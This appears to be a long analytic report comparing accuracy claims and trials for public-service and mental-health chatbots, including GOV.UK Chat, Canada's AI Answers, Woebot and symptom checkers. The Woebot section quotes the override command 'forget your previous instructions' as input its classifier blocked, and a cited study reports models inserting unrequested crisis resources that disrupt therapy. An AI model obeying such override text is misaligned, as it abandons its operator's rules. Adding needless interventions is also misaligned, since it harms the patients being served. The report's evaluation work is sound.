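The office gives two incompatible figures for how many questions experts evaluated in the first trial: 800, which would be 45% of the total, and 13%, or about 230. The smaller figure fits better with its statement that experts evaluated 30% of the questions across all three trials. In the third trial, software marked 174 of the 1,155 answers in the sample, so experts marked about 30% of that trial's questions.

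These samples are large enough to estimate everyday accuracy well, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way in the second trial and about 1 point in the third. The rise from 94% to 95% could easily be due to chance. The later rise to 96.7% is borderline, and the questions had changed by then because many of the new users came from pages about employment insurance, public service pensions, flu and measles. The trials are good evidence that accuracy held up as the service spread to new subjects.

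These results cover more than one version of the chatbot, though. On November 4, 2025, during the second trial, the government announced its budget, and staff added a new set of instructions for finance questions within the hour. The office says that all budget questions from the public got clear, accurate answers. A scripted service could hardly have responded so quickly, but staff wrote, tested and released the instructions in a single day, and the trial's 95% combines answers from before and after the change.

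Positive user ratings fell from 88% to 65% even though experts' scores rose. The office attributes the fall to more complex questions. People may also have marked down correct answers they didn't want to hear, such as that they didn't qualify for a benefit. An operator who tracked only one of these measures would have missed either the improvement experts saw or the drop in user satisfaction.

Follow-up questions in the same session were "2% more likely to contain errors". The difference is negligible if this means a 2% relative increase, but if it means two percentage points, the error rate was more than 50% higher than the overall 3.3%. The office considered the difference worth investigating, which suggests it meant percentage points. That reading would also fit the way a model's early mistakes stay in the prompt for later replies.

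### GOV.UK Chat and an outside test

The UK's GOV.UK Chat started from a lower score. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Its developers worked toward six criteria:

- groundedness, or keeping to the retrieved pages
- relevance and answer rate, meaning that the service answers questions within its scope and correctly handles others
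- factual accuracy
- factual completeness, meaning that the answer includes every necessary detail
- reliability, meaning consistent performance and answers
- reputational safety, meaning a low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate text that would embarrass the government

According to the Government Digital Service, each new version had to improve on at least one of six criteria without getting worse on the others. This rule helps prevent a gain on one criterion from hiding a loss on another, but it is only as reliable as the test for each criterion. The published 90% figure doesn't show how the service scored on each of the six.

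The developers also credit better underlying models for part of the improvement, and they have since built the service on Anthropic's Claude models, so the 76% and the 90% come from quite different systems. The service answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to questions it answered, about 79% of people with a suitable question got an accurate reply, 9% got an inaccurate one, and 12% got no answer, which is usually less harmful than an inaccurate one.

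The satisfaction figures are based on much less data. In a survey of app users, 73% found the service useful and 64% were satisfied, but the app study had only 45 survey responses. The percentages match 33 and 29 out of 45.

Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the team added GOV.UK Chat to the government's app on March 26 without advertising it. By the official launch on May 14, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the team reported the same performance as in its pilot.

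The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, tried the service that same month. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer to a question about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. The reply gave the right threshold, explained that other factors could matter and encouraged the user to check them.

Two other answers were worse. When LITRG asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax (the tax on an asset's rise in value), GOV.UK Chat said that no tax would arise. UK tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so a person who acted on that answer could face a large tax bill without having received any money to pay it.

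The other question came from an imaginary pensioner with a pension of £33,000 who wanted to know whether to give back a winter heating payment. The reply began with a plain no. The charge applies to people whose total taxable income is above £35,000, so the reply was right only if this person had less than about £2,000 of other income. Further down, it suggested checking total income and linked to the right page, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

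LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but it didn't publish a score and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Both findings can be true because the government's 90% was an average across all subjects. If a fifth of questions were about tax and the service got 80% of those right, it would average 90% overall by getting 92.5% of the rest right. Tax was among the most popular subjects after the March release, so a separate accuracy figure for it would be worth publishing.

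### What "accuracy" means in each figure

The headline percentages are not on the same scale, and ranking the services by them would be a mistake.

| System | Headline accuracy | Who marked the answers | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity, 2025 | Over 95% | The city's technology office | Some questions, and replies with "Room for Improvement" |
| Charlie, scripted | 70% | The tax agency's testers | The test questions and marking rules |
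| Charlie, generative | About 90% | The tax agency, before release | Any result from live use |
| AI Answers, trial 3 | 96.7% | Experts and, for 174 answers, software | How many correct answers were also fully useful |
| GOV.UK Chat | 90% | Subject experts and automated tools | Probably the questions that got no answer |

For AI Answers, accuracy is the share of answers without an error. The office calls an answer "golden" if it is fully correct and useful, and only 80.5% were golden in the second trial. Another 14.5% contained no error but fell short in some other way. In the third trial, the most common complaint was a link to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed, which is a minor fault. Leaving out an important condition would be more serious, but the published results don't show how many answers, if any, did so.

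The Government Digital Service uses a stricter rule. Its assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and the service says that "inaccurate" answers often address only part of the user's question. Some answers that Canadian experts would pass could therefore fail in Britain. Only a common marking scheme could show whether GOV.UK Chat's 90% reflects better or worse answers than AI Answers' 96.7%.

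The comptroller's recalculated accuracy range for MyCity, 84.8% to 92.7%, includes GOV.UK Chat's 90%, yet the city administration scrapped MyCity as unusable while the British government launched its chatbot nationwide. The outcomes probably differed because the teams defined accuracy differently. The published British and Canadian results do not separate serious errors from trivial ones, and samples of about a thousand answers are too small to rule out rare serious errors.

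### Why missing conditions are hard to catch

A reviewer can find invented facts by checking whether an official page supports each sentence of an answer. Any sentence without that support fails. Software can do much of this work, so operators can monitor groundedness on a large scale.

When a reply leaves out a condition, the reviewer has no sentence to check. They have to know the whole rule, notice which part is missing and judge whether it matters to this user. In the reply about the heating payment, a reviewer who checked the figures would have found nothing wrong, because £33,000 was below the £35,000 threshold. The fault was that the service answered no without first asking about other income.

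Such an answer is also right for most people. If one in 20 pensioners with a pension of that size had enough other income to owe the charge, the blunt "no" would be right for the other 19, and a tester who tried a typical case would pass it. Only the pensioner who owed the charge would be harmed, and they would have no way of seeing that anything was missing from the answer.

In the Canadian audit of phone calls, trained reviewers often missed omissions. Auditors re-marked a sample of 51 calls that the tax agency's quality evaluators had already marked. The published percentages imply that the agency's evaluators had rated 45 of the 51 calls as both accurate and complete. The auditors judged 43 accurate but only 34 complete. The gap was widest for business taxes, where the evaluators had approved all ten calls and the auditors found five incomplete. Human agents answered these calls, but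 an evaluator who overlooks a missing condition in a phone call will probably overlook one in a chatbot's reply.

Automated grading has the same weakness unless someone has specified what a complete answer must contain. A grader that compares a reply only with the passages the search found can't detect that the reply omits a condition from a page the search missed. New York's technology office defined a hallucination as a false or fabricated response, so its claim of nearly zero hallucinations could have been true while the chatbot was leaving out exceptions and refusing reasonable questions.

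General-purpose models make similar mistakes. The Open Data Institute, a UK research organization, checked models' answers to more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about public services against official guidance. The models were generally accurate, but all of them occasionally gave bad answers. One told a small charity to follow the standard tax return deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return it has to file and when. Making models answer more briefly reduced their factual accuracy. These models weren't set up to search official pages first, so the result may not apply to GOV.UK Chat or AI Answers. But both services aim for short answers, which could easily leave out conditions that affect the advice, such as a charity's legal form.

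### What outsiders find that operators miss

Operators usually grade the exchanges in their logs, but users seldom type exactly the same words, so the logs rarely show whether the same question gets the same answer. New York's report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, yet auditors found some by asking a question twice. The Markup had run the same test with ten people in 2024. Any operator could repeat it at almost no cost.

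Outsiders also bring different expertise. A housing lawyer who represents tenants knows which rules landlords get wrong, and LITRG knows that people forget the tax on gifts, so they ask questions where a plausible answer is likely to be false. Ordinary users mostly ask easier questions, so the error rates outsiders find are useless for estimating how often those users get wrong answers. But the outsiders' examples are very useful as test questions, particularly for an operator whose own test set comes from people who wrote the official guidance.

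Operators' figures can also be unreliable for ordinary administrative reasons. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service's data on its chatbots' performance is unreliable (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*), so the agency can't easily tell whether the chatbots work. Wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect tax returns (Cohn, 2026, *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*).

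Access to what real users asked gives operators a great advantage. The strongest design would combine that access with independent marking. Canadian auditors did this for phone calls by marking the tax agency's evaluations a second time, which was possible because the agency had kept the recordings. In none of the published tests of MyCity, Charlie, AI Answers or GOV.UK Chat did outsiders mark a random sample of real conversations a second time. Such a check may not be possible for Charlie's replacement unless the agency starts to keep at least a sample of chats with personal details removed.

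## Trials comparing scripted and generative mental health chatbots

Woebot Health published a trial that randomly assigned 79 adults to a scripted version of its therapy chatbot and 81 to a version in which a language model wrote some of the replies. The trial took place in October and November 2023. None of the companies and governments in the last two sections published a randomized trial comparing their old and new chatbots.

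### Two versions of Woebot

Campellone and colleagues describe a product deliberately limited to a few features. Both versions asked users how they felt and why, then led them to one of two exercises. People in a low mood examined a negative thought, and people in a good mood listed three things they were grateful for. Because the product was so limited, the language model was the main difference between the groups.

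The trial lasted two weeks and measured users' satisfaction, their sense of a bond with Woebot, how much they used it, and safety. It didn't measure whether anyone became less depressed or anxious. The company excluded people who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, and people who had attempted suicide in the past year.

The generative version of Woebot was a hybrid system that was still largely scripted. Its users averaged about 267 exchanges each, or roughly 21,600 in total, but the model generated only 2,207 replies. People had probably written the other nine-tenths or so of Woebot's replies in advance.

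When a user typed a message at a point where the model could reply, it went through five steps:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user might harm themselves or somebody else. If it found any, the software kept the message from the model and offered the user a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier checked whether the message was on topic. Gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" failed, while understandable typos such as "maybr" passed. Woebot steered users who failed this check back to the exercise.
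3. The software put the message into a prompt with rules that clinicians had helped to write. The model was not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words.
4. The model wrote a reply, and a filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, screened both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm.
5. The software checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words before the user saw it.

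The company trained the first classifier to find only "clear intent" to harm or a mention of recent action, so a user who wrote that their family would be better off without them might not have met the definition. In that case, only the later steps could have prevented the message from receiving a generated reply.

The classifier flagged messages from at least 17 of the 81 people in the generative group and 13 of 78 in the scripted group. The model never received those messages, so the trial can't show how it would have answered them. This was a sensible precaution, but it left users in a crisis dependent on the same classifier and fixed text in both versions.

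### The review of 2,207 replies

Before the trial, testers role-played 42 invented users. Each had a name, age, gender, short mental health history, life situation, current mood and three negative thoughts to work on. The testers saw no guardrail violations. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 7%, so these tests could reliably detect only common faults.

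After the trial, two staff members read each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled any disagreements. All the replies passed the review, which required that they give no advice or diagnosis, use no offensive language and not answer off-topic questions.

The reviewers also noted four replies that passed but were unwanted. Three were in Spanish, all in one session with a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they were "hungover". Woebot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

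That last reply would be harmless to many people but badly wrong for someone trying to stop drinking. Human writers had made the same kind of mistake in the scripts for Tessa and the older Woebot, where a cheerful line reached a person it didn't suit. The pass mark didn't cover such mistakes, so the guardrails could be "100% successful" and still allow some poor replies. The paper also counts the Spanish replies as passes in its results but calls them a "guardrail break" in its limitations.

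Ordinary safety habits can make a reply poor therapy. Prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, asks patients to relive a traumatic memory in detail, and a therapist who rushes to calm them interrupts the treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy, with three LLM judges scoring the replies from 0 to 1. All four models scored at least 0.91 for acknowledging what the patient had said, but in the most severe scenarios three scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. Those three calmed patients in the middle of the exercise or inserted crisis resources that it didn't call for. Woebot's four pass criteria would not have caught these faults. However, the study involved no patients, and LLM judges can be wrong.

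### How much the clean result proves

With no failures in 2,207 replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate, or about one reply in 736. At that rate, a service that sent 10,000 generated replies a day would break its guardrails about 14 times a day.

The upper bound is much higher if we count users instead of replies. With no failures among 81 users, up to 3.7% of users, or one in 27, could still get at least one such reply in two weeks. Each user received about 27 generated replies on average, and even a modest correlation of 0.1 between replies to the same user would raise the per-reply bound from 0.14% to about 0.5%.

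For people with a suicide plan, the trial gives no bound at all, because it had no such participants by design.

The company used two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001. OpenAI and Microsoft had retired both models before the paper came out in May 2025, so anyone who copied the five steps would have to test them again with a different model.

It is also unclear which steps mattered, because the paper doesn't report how many replies the filters blocked. Campellone and colleagues suggest a study that removes the guardrails one layer at a time. All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which paid for the trial and keeps the data confidential. Outsiders can apply for access, but they can't freely download the replies and score them again.

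### Users' reactions to the two versions

The clearest difference between the versions was in how accurately they summarized users' problems. After a user described a problem, Woebot summarized it and asked whether the summary was right. Users confirmed 286 of 292 summaries (98%) in the generative group and 178 of 258 (69%) in the scripted group. The company's staff only counted the users' answers, which limited their ability to mark the summaries favorably.

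The gap is too large to be due to chance. Even under the very cautious assumption that each participant counts as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 18 to 40 percentage points. The likely reason is that a script has to fit a problem into one of its categories, while a model can repeat the user's own words back to them. In the paper's example, a user reports a stressful day and says "I'm depressed", Woebot suggests that the stress has left them feeling down, and the user answers "pretty much".

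Understanding the user's problem matters because a scripted chatbot that misreads it may open the wrong exercise. But it is easy to agree with a paraphrase, and better understanding didn't make users more satisfied. Average satisfaction was 23.5 in the generative group and 24 in the scripted group, on a scale from 8 to 32. Both groups rated their bond with Woebot at 3.9 out of 5 by the end. People with the scripted version had more sessions (12.7 against 10.7) and more exchanges (342 against 267). Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version was more efficient, but it may have held people's interest less well. Without a measure of symptoms, the trial can't show which explanation is right.

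Users' expectations probably don't explain the results. In the generative group, 66% correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If everyone had to pick one of the two, about two-thirds of each group believed they were using the generative version.

The company didn't size the trial to detect differences between the groups. With about 80 people in each, the confidence interval for a difference in average scores extends about 0.3 standard deviations either way. Either version could therefore have a modest advantage that the satisfaction scores didn't show.

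### Combining the trials of each kind

Small trials give imprecise results, so researchers usually pool them. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, combined 15 studies, nine of scripted chatbots and six of LLM chatbots. The studies compared a chatbot with no treatment, self-help reading or care from a person. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. A positive figure means the chatbot group improved more, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

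| Symptom and type of chatbot | Studies | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, scripted | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression, LLM | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety, scripted | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety, LLM | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

LLM chatbots have higher estimated effects than scripted chatbots on both depression and anxiety, but the only interval that excludes zero is the one for scripted chatbots and depression. The interval for LLM chatbots and depression includes both serious harm and a benefit larger than most treatments achieve, mainly because there were only three studies. For anxiety, the results of the LLM studies also differed sharply.

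The data do not show that LLM chatbots work better than scripted ones, despite their higher estimates, or that the two kinds work equally well, despite the lack of a significant difference. Du and colleagues lean toward equal effectiveness when they call the difference "not practically significant". In their direct comparison for depression, scripted chatbots did worse by 0.095, with an interval from 0.754 worse to 0.565 better.

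To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers must first decide how large a difference they would ignore, say 0.2, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval for depression reaches almost four times that limit in one direction and almost three times in the other. If the two chatbots really were equal, a single trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing this test, compared with about 80 in Woebot's trial.

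Three of the five LLM studies on anxiety compared the chatbot with human care, while most of the evidence on scripted chatbots comes from comparisons with no treatment or a book. Part of any gap between the two kinds of chatbot may come from this difference, and more studies of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

Reviewers also disagree about which chatbots belong in which group. According to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, one review classed Woebot as retrieval-based (it picks from stored replies) and another classed it as "AI-driven". With only three studies in a group, moving one could change the result substantially. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* used the broader label and found a benefit of 0.40 for depression (0.17 to 0.62) across ten studies. It found almost no benefit for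 anxiety, 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15), far below the 0.71 in the table.

### How rarely studies test whether LLM chatbots work

Few trials are available to pool because most research on LLM chatbots stops before efficacy testing. In a 2025 review of 160 studies published from 2020 to 2024, Hua, Siddals and Ma sorted the research into three stages: bench tests of the technology, pilot studies of whether people will use it, and tests of efficacy in reducing symptoms. Only 16% of the LLM studies tested efficacy, and 77% were still in early validation. Across all types of chatbot, 47% of studies tested efficacy. Suhas and colleagues, citing the same review, put the figure for scripted chatbots at 50%.

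The gap is partly because LLM chatbots are newer. They made up 45% of new studies in 2024, and researchers usually run bench tests before they recruit patients. The 16% is a share of studies, and some products have several studies while many have none, so it doesn't measure the share of chatbots in use that have been through a trial.

A later review, *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 20 studies and found no registered randomized trial among them and no independent clinical validation in real care. Only three studies mentioned possible harms, and none systematically tested its model on high-risk users. The review does not include the Therabot trial, which appeared about two months before its May 2025 search, so it is a poor guide to whether trials exist. It is better evidence that developers usually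 test chatbots by scoring their text.

*Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies in which 99.3% tested closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version. Without that detail, even a good trial is hard to use, because an operator can't tell whether it tested the model its own chatbot uses.

### Newer trials of generative chatbots

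Several larger trials published since the one at Woebot measured symptoms, but none compared a generative chatbot with a scripted one.

| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Effect on symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders |
| Limbic Care | 540 adults | Digital workbook | No difference |
| ChatMind | 147 adults | ChatGPT, and no treatment | Less depression than with no treatment, no difference from ChatGPT |
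| A conversational AI platform | 995 students | Group therapy, and a waiting list | Less anxiety than with either |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms among Therabot users fell by an average of 51% in people with depression, 31% in people with anxiety and 19% in people at risk of eating disorders. These figures measure change from before treatment, and people often join a trial when they feel worst and would have improved anyway. The effects compared with the waiting list were still between 0.63 and 0.90 standard deviations, larger than most in the pooled studies.

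But a person monitored every interaction with Therabot, according to the Associated Press article *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast moving and complicated landscape*. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, or about one intervention for every four of the 106 Therabot users.

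The Limbic Care trial comes closest to isolating what a generative model adds. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave both groups the same course for six weeks. One group read it as a workbook, and the other worked through it in conversation with an app. The app is a hybrid system that retrieves expert-checked text when users ask for specific therapeutic information and sends people in a crisis to outside help.

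People given the app opened it 2.4 times as often as people given the workbook opened theirs, and used it for 3.8 times as long, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook group's. A trial of this size can usually estimate a difference to within about 0.17 standard deviations, so a large benefit from the generative format is unlikely. Users who chose the app's guided therapy sessions did improve more, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. Most of the authors work for Limbic, which makes their finding of no added benefit on symptoms a little more convincing. Like the Woebot trial, this one excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves.

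Limbic also designed a trial in which 227 people had a single text session with a therapist, an LLM, or an LLM inside the company's control software. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that the LLM inside the control software got the best ratings. As the workbook trial shows, good ratings of one session are weak evidence of recovery.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy app, ChatMind, with plain ChatGPT over three weeks. Depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT, relative to people who got neither, but groups of 44 and 60 are too small to prove that the two are equally effective. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished their sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group. Nobody reported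 a safety incident, but the trial left out people in psychiatric treatment, and 104 chatbot users are too few to reveal rare harms.

The trial with students was the largest. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes the product only as "conversational AI", which can also mean a scripted system. After 12 weeks, anxiety scores in the AI group, on a scale from 0 to 21, were 2.17 points lower than in the group therapy arm and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list. The group therapy and waiting list scores therefore differed by only 0.02 points, which suggests that group therapy did essentially nothing for anxiety. Outperforming it is much less impressive than outperforming an effective therapy.

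AI users did benefit compared with the waiting list, though, and most of the benefit remained three months later. This is encouraging because the effects had largely disappeared by then in a pooled analysis of 18 earlier chatbot trials, cited by Suhas and colleagues. No serious adverse events occurred among 336 AI users, which puts the upper bound on their rate at about 0.9%.

In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, young adults became less anxious with either an AI or a peer counselor, but in the main analysis neither worked better than no treatment. Both would have seemed to work if the researchers had looked only at scores before and after treatment.

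### Woebot's closure

In April 2025 Woebot Health announced that it would retire its app on June 30 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for marketing authorization (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). Those requirements had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and the FDA then had no guidance on how to test products built on large language models (LLMs). The agency's advisers did not discuss such products until that November (Orrick, *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression*, 2025).

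Darcy's account suggests a wider argument, that expensive validation drives out careful products and leaves the public with careless ones, and some of the evidence fits. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users turned to LLMs for their mental health. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that millions of people use general chatbots and wellness apps this way, partly because they are cheap and therapists are scarce. A company that promises to treat depression has to satisfy the FDA, while one that offers a general assistant usually doesn't, even if people confide in both.

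Good trials are also hard to run. When a London health service tested Wysa, an older rival of Woebot, on patients waiting for therapy, it screened 2,161 people and randomized 76, of whom 30 dropped out. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports nearly identical average improvement in depression with and without the app (2.62 and 2.59 points), but with so few people, the result is almost uninformative.

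The argument has weak points. Woebot's staff had vetted its script, but the FDA had never authorized the product. In 2021 the agency gave a Woebot program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up a review but doesn't replace it. The closure was also one company's decision, explained by the person who made it, and nobody has published data on whether Woebot's users moved to ChatGPT, switched to another app or stopped using such tools.

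Not every closure is a loss. Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, reports that Joe Braidwood closed Yara, a generative therapy app, because he had come to think it was too dangerous. A developer who can't show that a product is safe for people in a crisis may be right to withdraw it, regardless of what competitors do.

If the FDA had accepted the 2023 trial as sufficient, the generative Woebot could have gone on sale with no evidence that it relieved depression and no test on people with a suicide plan. Cheaper approval would have kept the Woebot name on the market but given users little more protection than an untested app. Darcy's complaint is a better argument for clear rules on what to test, and for public funding of trials that small companies can't afford, than for cheaper approval. It also supports testing the general chatbots that people already use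 for therapy, whose makers can now avoid the cost of trials by promising less. Darcy kept a team of nine to build a new product, which Aguilar reports will avoid the FDA.

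## Experiments on medical triage

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. People triage themselves when they choose between calling an ambulance, making an appointment and resting at home. Doctors can agree in advance on the right choice for a written case, so triage advice is easier to score than therapy. Researchers have tested scripted and generative systems on similar cases and, in one randomized trial, measured whether advice from each improved people's decisions.

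### How a symptom checker reaches its advice

A symptom checker is an app or website that asks about someone's symptoms and advises how urgently to seek care. The UK's National Health Service launched one, NHS 111 online, in 2017. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of symptom checkers, LLMs and unaided members of the public. Some of the symptom checkers followed rules from established triage guidelines, and others used a medical knowledge base that their developers had built.

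Some developers use a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely each condition is. The knowledge base holds estimates of how common each condition is and how often it causes each symptom. To take invented numbers, suppose one in 1,000 people who report a bad headache has bleeding around the brain. Suppose also that the pain peaks within seconds in 80% of those people but in only 2% of everyone else. If a user reports that the pain peaked within seconds, the probability of bleeding becomes

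(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%, almost forty times higher than before. The program can then ask whichever question would narrow down the possibilities most, and calculate again. At the end, a rule converts the probabilities into advice. Bleeding is still unlikely at 4%, but a sensible rule sends this user to hospital because missing it could be fatal.

Such a program is still a scripted system, because people wrote all of its advice in advance, but it is far more complex than a simple script and harder to vet. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow over a billion combinations of answers, so doctors can approve every line of advice without seeing which advice most combinations produce. They have to test a sample, as they would with a generative model. The main advantage over a generative model is that the same answers normally produce the same advice, and developers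 can trace a mistake to a particular rule or number and correct it.

The quality of a knowledge base depends on its sources. The review by Kopka and colleagues cites a report that one symptom checker, Symptoma, had drawn on a homeopathy website that wasn't based on evidence. Most of the studies gave little or no information about where the tools' medical knowledge came from.

### How researchers test with written cases

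Most tests use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) traces the usual method to a 2015 study with 45 vignettes: 15 emergencies, 15 cases for an ordinary appointment and 15 that people could treat at home. Two doctors agreed on the right level of urgency for each. A researcher then typed the cases into each symptom checker and counted how many it got right.

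This method has several weaknesses. Many vignettes come from textbooks, so they are clearer than the vague complaints people usually have. Clinicians often write them with hindsight and include test results that no patient at home would have. A symptom checker may also ask a question the vignette doesn't answer. Doctors who enter the cases tend to answer from experience, while laypeople guess or skip the question. This may be one reason the measured accuracy of a single tool, Symptomate, ranged from 11.5% to 77.8% across studies.

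The review's average results also differ greatly by urgency:

| | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergencies | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care cases | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |
| Range of overall accuracy | 11.5–90.0% | 57.8–76.0% | 47.3–62.4% |

The ranges for symptom checkers and LLMs cover individual products, while the range for laypeople covers group averages. The range for LLMs is narrow partly because few studies had tested them, and those studies mostly tested versions of GPT. Patients did not type in their own symptoms in any of those studies.

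The mix of cases can determine which kind of system looks better. With equal numbers of each type, as in the 2015 study, the averages in the table would give symptom checkers an overall accuracy of 62% and LLMs 57%. Kopka and colleagues tested ChatGPT versions on a more realistic mix of 45 cases from people who had asked for help online: two emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases. With that mix, symptom checkers would still score 62%, but LLMs would score 69%. These totals are rough because the averages come from different studies.

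A program can also have high overall accuracy and still give dangerous advice. One that told everybody to make an ordinary appointment would get 30 of those 45 cases right, or 67%, but miss both emergencies. The best of the 22 ChatGPT versions scored 74%.

### Ada and ChatGPT in a randomized trial

People may ignore good advice from a symptom checker, so Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested people's decisions as well as the tools in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. In March 2024 they recruited 600 people in Germany without professional medical training. Each read one of 27 real cases and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, one of the most accurate symptom checkers in earlier studies, and chose again.

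Correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's advice. They barely changed with ChatGPT's (54.8% before and 54.2% after). The difference between the tools was too large to be due to chance. The published percentages imply these numbers of correct decisions:

| | Ada: before | Ada: after | ChatGPT: before | ChatGPT: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
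| Non-emergencies | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Self-care cases | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| All cases | 160 of 301 | 194 of 301 | 164 of 299 | 162 of 299 |

Of the 34 extra correct decisions in the Ada group, 29 were in self-care cases. The trial is therefore good evidence that Ada can spare people unnecessary appointments, but weak evidence that it makes them safer. The ChatGPT group's total barely changed because it made more correct decisions about emergencies and appointments but fewer about self-care. Both groups recognized more emergencies after seeing the advice, but with 22 people in each, those gains could be due to chance.

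Interviews with 24 other people, who used the tools themselves, suggest some reasons for the difference. Several liked Ada's estimates of how many people with their symptoms had each condition, and missed them in ChatGPT's answers. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the most serious possibilities first. People who felt confused or overwhelmed by the information tended to choose more urgent care.

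The trial has important limits. Participants saw only result screens. For Ada, three researchers had entered each case separately and used the majority result. For ChatGPT, they had pasted the case into a standard question. This made the comparison better controlled, but it removed the conversation, where a generative model might have its largest advantage or disadvantage. Participants were also judging someone else's symptoms, and the model is now old. The researchers had picked a strong symptom checker, so a health service with a poor one shouldn't expect Ada's results.

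### What happens when people describe the symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to the models themselves. A team led from Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios. For each, they chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

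When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

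Accuracy fell in two steps. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with incomplete information, and only seven of them added symptoms later. Users then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, and users' final lists were hardly more accurate.

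The models also made mistakes. When two users described a brain bleed in very similar words, one response advised emergency care and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

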